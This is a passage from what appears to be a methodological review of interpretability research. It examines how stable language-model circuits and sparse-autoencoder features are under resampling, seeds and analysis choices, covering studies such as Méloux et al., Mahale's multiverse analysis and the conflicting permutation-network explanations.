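| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Two 20-edge circuits found on different bootstrap resamples would typically share about 14 edges. That is poor for circuits meant to identify the mechanism, but far better than chance, because two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would almost never share any. *Explanation Multiplicity* also found circuits of a fixed size more stable than random ones, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42.

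The averages combine very different results. The GPT-2 small circuit for subject-verb agreement is a single edge, which appeared in every resample and scored a perfect 1.00. Without this circuit, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

The paraphrase figures leave out subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits had errors of around 75% under the other two methods. Across the five model-task combinations with results for all three methods, the mean Jaccard index was 0.43 under the bootstrap, 0.75 on new data and 0.80 under paraphrase. The circuit errors were 38%, 16% and 15% respectively, so paraphrasing has almost no advantage over new data when the tasks are the same.

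Circuits in GPT-2 small were more stable than those in the Llama models. On IOI, the mean Jaccard index under the bootstrap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, and 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models. Méloux and colleagues worry that circuit discovery may work worse in the larger models that people most want to understand. But circuit size may explain part of the gap. On the original data, the IOI circuit had 20 edges in GPT-2 small and only seven in each Llama model. Swapping one edge lowers the index to 0.90 for a 20-edge circuit and to 0.75 for a seven-edge one.

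### Why the bootstrap looks worse than new data

Oddly, resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. But two bootstrap datasets, unlike two new ones, share whatever was unusual about the original prompts. If the datasets were otherwise alike, the bootstrap circuits should be at least as similar to one another as the circuits from new prompts.

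Repeated prompts probably don't explain a gap this large either. A bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times, but for an average this reproduces the right amount of sampling error. That isn't guaranteed after a hard cutoff, so the bootstrap could misstate a circuit's instability somewhat.

The likeliest one is that the methods used different data. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues took a dataset from the paper that introduced EAP-IG and a generator from Wang and colleagues' original study. The bootstrap redraws an existing dataset, while the new datasets have to come from a generator. The circuit errors on IOI fit this explanation:

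| Model | Original dataset | Bootstrap | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 66% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 69% | 69% | 22% |

Redrawing the original prompts barely changed the error, which was already high. The Jaccard indices are consistent with this. On IOI and the year task, which both combined an existing dataset with a generator, the index was on average 0.32 higher for new data than for the bootstrap. On subject-verb agreement, where all the prompts came from one generator, it was only 0.11 higher for the Llama models.

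So 0.561 doesn't isolate the effect of redrawing the prompts, and the comparison can't tell us whether the bootstrap overstates instability. Bootstrapping one of the generated datasets and comparing the result with other generated datasets of the same size would answer that question. The sizes should match because larger samples give more precise scores. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number of examples grew.

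Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, avoided repeated prompts by drawing four sets of 1,000 without replacement from about 10,000. They also traced some of the instability to the scoring formula. Write $a^k$ for an edge's activation after step $k$ of $K$ and $g^k$ for the slope there. EAP-IG gives every slope equal weight, while their method, CEAP, weights each slope by how far the activation moved in that step:

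$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, with slopes of 1 and 5. EAP-IG gives 3 because it weights the two slopes equally. CEAP gives 1.4 because it weights each slope by the change in activation. In the CEAP experiments, CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits and were about as faithful to the model, so better scoring can remove some of the instability without more prompts.

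### A minimum of 0.8, and whether unstable edges matter

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are, including the mean Jaccard index across bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest that this mean should exceed 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

Only one of their own eight bootstrap results passes, the one for the single-edge circuit. A circuit can also pass and still be wrong. On new subject-verb datasets, the circuits in Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.80 but disagreed with the model on 77% of prompts. On the year task, the instruction-tuned model's circuits scored only 0.51 but disagreed less often, on 18% of prompts.

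The distribution of Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small had several peaks, which suggests that the search finds a few distinct circuits rather than variations on one. A mean can hide this pattern, so reporting how often each edge appeared would be more informative than the average alone.

Unstable edges may be interchangeable, which is a harder objection to the minimum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Components A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. A search that alternated between these circuits would produce pairs with a Jaccard index of zero, although every circuit worked. More prompts wouldn't help. But if researchers force A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, and the circuit with only B can't reproduce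 that. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components passes both tests.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found something similar in real models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They drew the tokens from groups that differed in how common they were in the training data, and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

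Their procedure could detect a real difference, as it did in six small models trained to use different components for two rules. On the copying task, it had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller ones.

They also warn that many studies check circuits leniently, keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit may therefore pass the lenient test because of edges outside the published list.

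For some uses, the exact edges hardly matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to calculate a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When it redrew the examples for Gemma-2 2B, the Jaccard index of the edges between draws was 0.58 for sycophancy and 0.77 for toxic text. The vectors remained nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, and their effect on behaviour barely changed. The test used only two draws, but each vector averages over many parts of the circuit, so replacing a few makes little difference.

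Circuits can fail when the kind of prompt changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took pairs of variants of the same task and tested the circuit from one variant on the other. The circuits often failed, including on IOI in all three models tested. Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for two groups of subject-verb templates in GPT-2 small shared almost no edges. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit for a task that can be phrased in countless ways.

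This seems to conflict with the average of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrase. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites them as showing that paraphrasing changes circuits markedly, which that average hardly supports. The two results may be compatible if each paraphrased dataset mixes several phrasings, since the differences would then partly average out. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, compared circuits for individual prompts between templates.

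Some apparent failures on individual prompts result from how unfaithfulness is measured. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and define unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.06, the unfaithfulness is 2, which looks like a severe failure even though the effects differ by only 0.04. They therefore consider most of this variation across prompts harmless.

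A fixed minimum of 0.8 is too crude to separate these cases. A team that wants to steer a model needs to show that the steering works on other prompts. A team that names particular edges as the mechanism needs more evidence, so it should report how often each edge recurred and test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. *CIRCUS* (2026) also keeps recurring edges, but it varies the pruning threshold instead of the data.

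### Whether there is a finding at all

A stable circuit may still be no better than many others. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher about half the time. The test allows anything between 40% and 60%.
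- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from artificial models with known mechanisms, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and the year circuit, both from GPT-2 small, failed all three. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year circuit were unnecessary.

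Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A circuit passes if the data don't show a clear violation, so a test with few prompts is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real violation.

Another, less strict test compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Large random circuits do badly because they can still miss an edge that matters. So the IOI circuit is a real finding, though it is incomplete and could be smaller.

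*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the whole method on an untrained network as well and comparing the results. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

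For a neural network, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, run the same analysis and repeat this $B$ times. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the result for the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ the result for random network $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

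In one experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish any layer's results from those of probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks. The words themselves already carry much of this information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers.

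BERT may still encode information about sentiment, but comparing the result with guessing doesn't measure how much training contributed. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They did quite well from the input embeddings alone, but by the last layers, probes on the trained network were clearly more accurate than probes on networks with random layers.

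These experiments used probes, not circuits. Testing a circuit this way would take longer because researchers would have to run the entire search on each random network. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. It also suggests comparisons that need less computation, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the labels.

### Sparse autoencoders and the training seed

Training a sparse autoencoder with a different seed can produce a different list of features to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that just 30% of the features were shared across seeds for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. The popular TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations, was less stable than an older one. They conclude that such features are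 a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The much higher figure may be due to the smaller model and fewer features.

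The average combines two groups of features: many that came back in nearly every run, and a smaller number that almost never did. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity.

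The unstable features are not pure noise, because together they cover much the same region of the activation space in every run. Each seed divides that region differently, so the individual features change while what they jointly represent stays similar, as with interchangeable edges.

The original NeurIPS example of an error bar, variation across random seeds, applies directly to an interpretability study here. A team that downloads a finished autoencoder and trains nothing still needs this error bar, because the autoencoder's features depend on the seed used to train it. A team that builds its argument on a single feature should look for it in a second autoencoder trained with another seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new autoencoders from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these reconstructed the model's activations almost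 as well as ordinary autoencoders.

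## Whether circuits stay the same under other reasonable analysis choices

Two teams studying the same model with the same prompts might use different metrics or switch components off in different ways, and both teams' choices could be reasonable. Redrawing the prompts or changing a training seed doesn't vary these choices. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of reasonable choices and counts how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists developed the approach because researchers who choose among many analyses without reporting it can make almost any result look significant.

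Ajay Mahale applied it to circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026). European Union law requires companies to document how their high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would write compatible documents. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small with the IOI task, after preregistering the analysis and drafting an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

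### 15,840 specifications for one task

Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation:

- the objective that the search uses to score connections (seven options)
- the method of switching components off (seven)
- the source of the corrupted prompts (four, for the five switching-off methods that use them)
- the metric for judging the circuit (four)
- the threshold (three)
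- the prompt variant (two)
- the random seed (five).

That makes 18,480 specifications. One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of a software bug, which Mahale did not fix because the software was part of what the study tested. This left 15,840 specifications.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. The flip rate $F$ is the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications produce statement $c$, then

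$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

For example, if six of ten specifications produce one statement and four produce another, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

Only 7,561 of the specifications produced a statement, and the flip rate among these was 73.2%. The most common statement, which covered 41.1% of them, attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. Mahale had proposed accepting such evidence only if the most common statement covered at least 80% of specifications, far more than the 41.1% found here.

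The circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.04 between pairs, though this is still well above what random circuits of typical size would have.

### What an error bar over seeds leaves out

Mahale also calculated how often two specifications disagree when they share one of the seven choices.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
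| Method of switching off | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Agreeing on the metric reduces disagreement the most, but more than half of the pairs of teams that do so still disagree. Agreeing on the seed lowers the flip rate by only 0.0009, so teams that share a seed disagree almost as often as any others. The seed in this study selects the prompts, so an error bar over seeds would show how much the result varies with the prompts, but not how much teams with the same seed disagree because of their other choices.

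Changing the seed could still have an effect despite the 0.0009. Measuring that effect would require comparing specifications that differ only in the seed, and the pairs in this calculation usually differ in several other ways too. An error bar over seeds could therefore be wide or narrow, but either way readers shouldn't take it as the uncertainty of the whole analysis.

The most influential analysis choice also depends on which result you measure. The switching-off method and the source of corrupted prompts together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the metric explained less than 1%. But a conference that standardised the switching-off method for this reason would barely reduce disagreement about the final statement.

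### Discarded specifications and very large circuits

The 73.2% is a poor estimate of how often two real teams would disagree, because the threshold rule discarded far more specifications for some metrics than for others. Overall, it discarded the 52.3% of specifications that had no acceptable circuit. The share was 0.3% for comprehensiveness (how much performance drops when the circuit is removed), 68% for logit difference and 78% for sufficiency (how well the circuit performs alone). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%, and logit difference, the usual metric for IOI, accounts for only 17%.

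Another problem is that the rule selected circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 edges. Of these, 2,067 had 10,000 edges, nearly a third of all the edges in GPT-2 small, and they all led to the same statement. Much of the apparent conflict between "early layers" and "late layers" therefore comes from comparing very large circuits with very small ones, and few researchers would publish a circuit containing nearly a third of a model's edges.

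Mahale checked for this by comparing only circuits of equal size. The flip rate fell to 27% for discovered circuits, and was 42% for random ones. Even when the statements were only about layers, 27% of equal-sized pairs disagreed. But these averages include the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which never disagreed with others of the same size. Without them, the published figures imply a flip rate of about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones.

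The flip rate also depends on the program that writes the statements. It was 39.5% for a version with two possible statements and 76.8% for one with twelve. These results all come from one small model on one task. Mahale preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### When a different method asks a different question

Changing a few settings can replace most of a circuit. In their study of bootstrap instability, Méloux and colleagues also ran seven configurations of the search on the same data. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on the year task, the median circuit, computed from all seven, had 28 edges. One configuration found a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the median circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Part of this low overlap comes from the difference in size, which limited the index to at most 0.36. The two circuits disagreed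 with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

A finished circuit's score also depends on how researchers test it. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand and reported that it still recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they switched off everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed three details of this test: whether they switched off whole components or single connections, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with single connections and separate positions, had a median score well over 100%.

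A circuit's score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Calculating percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

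Some of these differences arise because the methods measure different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose weights were compiled from a known program, so they could work out which connections it needs. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting its value to zero destroys the positions, which makes it seem essential. Both results are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

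Zeroing activations suits researchers who want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, while replacing them with their average values is better for studying only how the model picks the right name.

A multiverse analysis can count two correct answers to different questions as a disagreement. Such cases explain little of Mahale's result, though, because 70.1% of pairs that used the same switching-off method still disagreed.

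### Whether different circuits carry out one mechanism

A more fundamental objection is that a high flip rate may mostly reflect which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to pick. The interchangeable edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found suggest this possibility. If a model has several routes to an answer, a search that deletes connections one at a time keeps only one of them, and a small difference in the data can decide which.

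Their repeated searches support this. In the largest of their five Pythia models, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same kind of tokens. Yet each circuit scored about as well on another search's test data as on its own, and the ratio of the two scores stayed between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models.

They also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common tokens. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the swap worked best late in the network, where the activation may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap would transfer the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

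Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse did not behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right in 60.3% of cases, but circuits with the same success rates would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of about 59.7%. The circuits succeeded at similar rates but on different prompts.

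This is a good reply to the claim that all the circuits in the multiverse are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they represent different mechanisms. The circuits got only 51% of prompts right at the sizes where they did worst. If the test was to choose between two names, 51% is no better than guessing, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. Mahale's best circuits got 95% right, so their kappa depends on whether their few errors coincide.

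Kappa also makes sense only if all the circuits were tested on the same prompts. The specifications had different prompts because their seeds and prompt variants differed, and Mahale doesn't describe a common test set.

The same correction for chance agreement weakens one argument for interchangeable circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model. Their circuits were right about 86–95% of the time, so pairs with independent errors would agree on roughly 76–91% of examples. Their case depends much more on the finding that the shared edges recovered nearly all of the performance.

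The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale also changed the method and included circuits that barely worked. One good method may well find interchangeable circuits even if a mixture of good and bad methods doesn't. A follow-up study could test this by taking only the circuits in Mahale's multiverse that perform nearly as well as the full model and checking whether the edges they share are enough.

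If those circuits turned out to be interchangeable, the model could still have one mechanism for the task, but a paper that attributes the behaviour to ten particular edges would be misleading if ten others would also suffice.

### When more data doesn't help

Several explanations may fit equally well even with unlimited data. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it differs from sampling error, which shrinks as researchers add prompts.

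Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, demonstrated the problem on networks small enough to examine completely. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, so more data would not have revealed anything new about the network's behaviour.

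In one study, researchers tried every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be described as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each step. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

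Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These were toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since a circuit only had to give the right output on its own. Stricter tests can rule out some of the candidates.

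Non-identifiability could explain why analysis choices matter so much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if many explanations fit, a minor setting can determine which one a search returns. But unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability. Méloux and colleagues note in their later paper on statistical estimation that too few prompts or a crude approximation could also cause instability, and researchers can fix both. Some of Mahale's flip rate may also come from poor methods.

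Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Engineers who want to predict or change a model's behaviour may accept any explanation that lets them do so. But finding 85 equally good circuits is a serious problem for a scientific paper meant to identify the algorithm a network uses.

### Two explanations of the same network

The two peer-reviewed studies that Lan and colleagues use to argue for auditing show how this can happen. Both examined small networks that had learned to combine permutations. A permutation is a reordering of some items, and doing two in a row is equivalent to doing a single permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so the network has to combine 14,400 possible ordered pairs.

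Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that put item 1 in position 5. Each neuron helps rule out one coset, and together the neurons rule out every answer but one.

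Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted the coset explanation equally well. Stander and colleagues couldn't find the rest, except in a simple case where the matrices are 1 or −1. They also tested a prediction that followed only from their explanation. If neurons detect groups by whether two signals cancel out, then a neuron that responds to both positive and negative sums should work better than the usual kind, which ignores negative ones. They made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average error measure fell from about two millionths to almost nothing.

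Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. The neurons have both the matrix structure and the coset structure, because the matrices only shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. Both teams had missed how the neurons work together. Lan and colleagues blame the conflict on inconsistent methods, but Stander and colleagues had used the same setup as the other team. It seems more likely that each team found a real pattern and mistook it for the whole algorithm.

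Wu and colleagues also tested explanations in a demanding way, by turning each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 questions. A good explanation should make such a program both fast and precise. The program from their own explanation took about a third as long as trying every question, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, so the reconciliation is incomplete as well. The program from the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues admit they may have translated that explanation too pessimistically.

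They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but the earlier results supported it only weakly.

### Which checklist question would have caught it

Both of the conflicting papers appeared at ICML, but they can still be used to test the current NeurIPS checklist. Questions 4 and 5, which cover information and code, would not have exposed the problem, because Stander and colleagues were able to recreate the original experiment. Question 7, which covers error bars, would not have helped either. Stander and colleagues averaged their interventions over 128 networks, and a narrow error bar around those averages would have made an incomplete explanation look better supported.

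Question 1, on whether the claims match the results, comes closest. Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network, and a sceptical reviewer could have asked what their explanation left out. But they believed their claim, so they could sincerely have answered Yes.

The older AAAI and NAACL forms might handle disagreements like those in Mahale's study better, because they include a question about how many settings the authors tried. But a team that tried only one specification would truthfully report one, and readers still wouldn't know whether another would have changed the conclusion.

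It would be more useful to ask authors which other explanation could produce the same results and how they told the two apart. Stander and colleagues could have given an excellent answer, since they compared their explanation with its rival point by point and found a test that favoured theirs. But neither team had thought of the explanation that combined the two.
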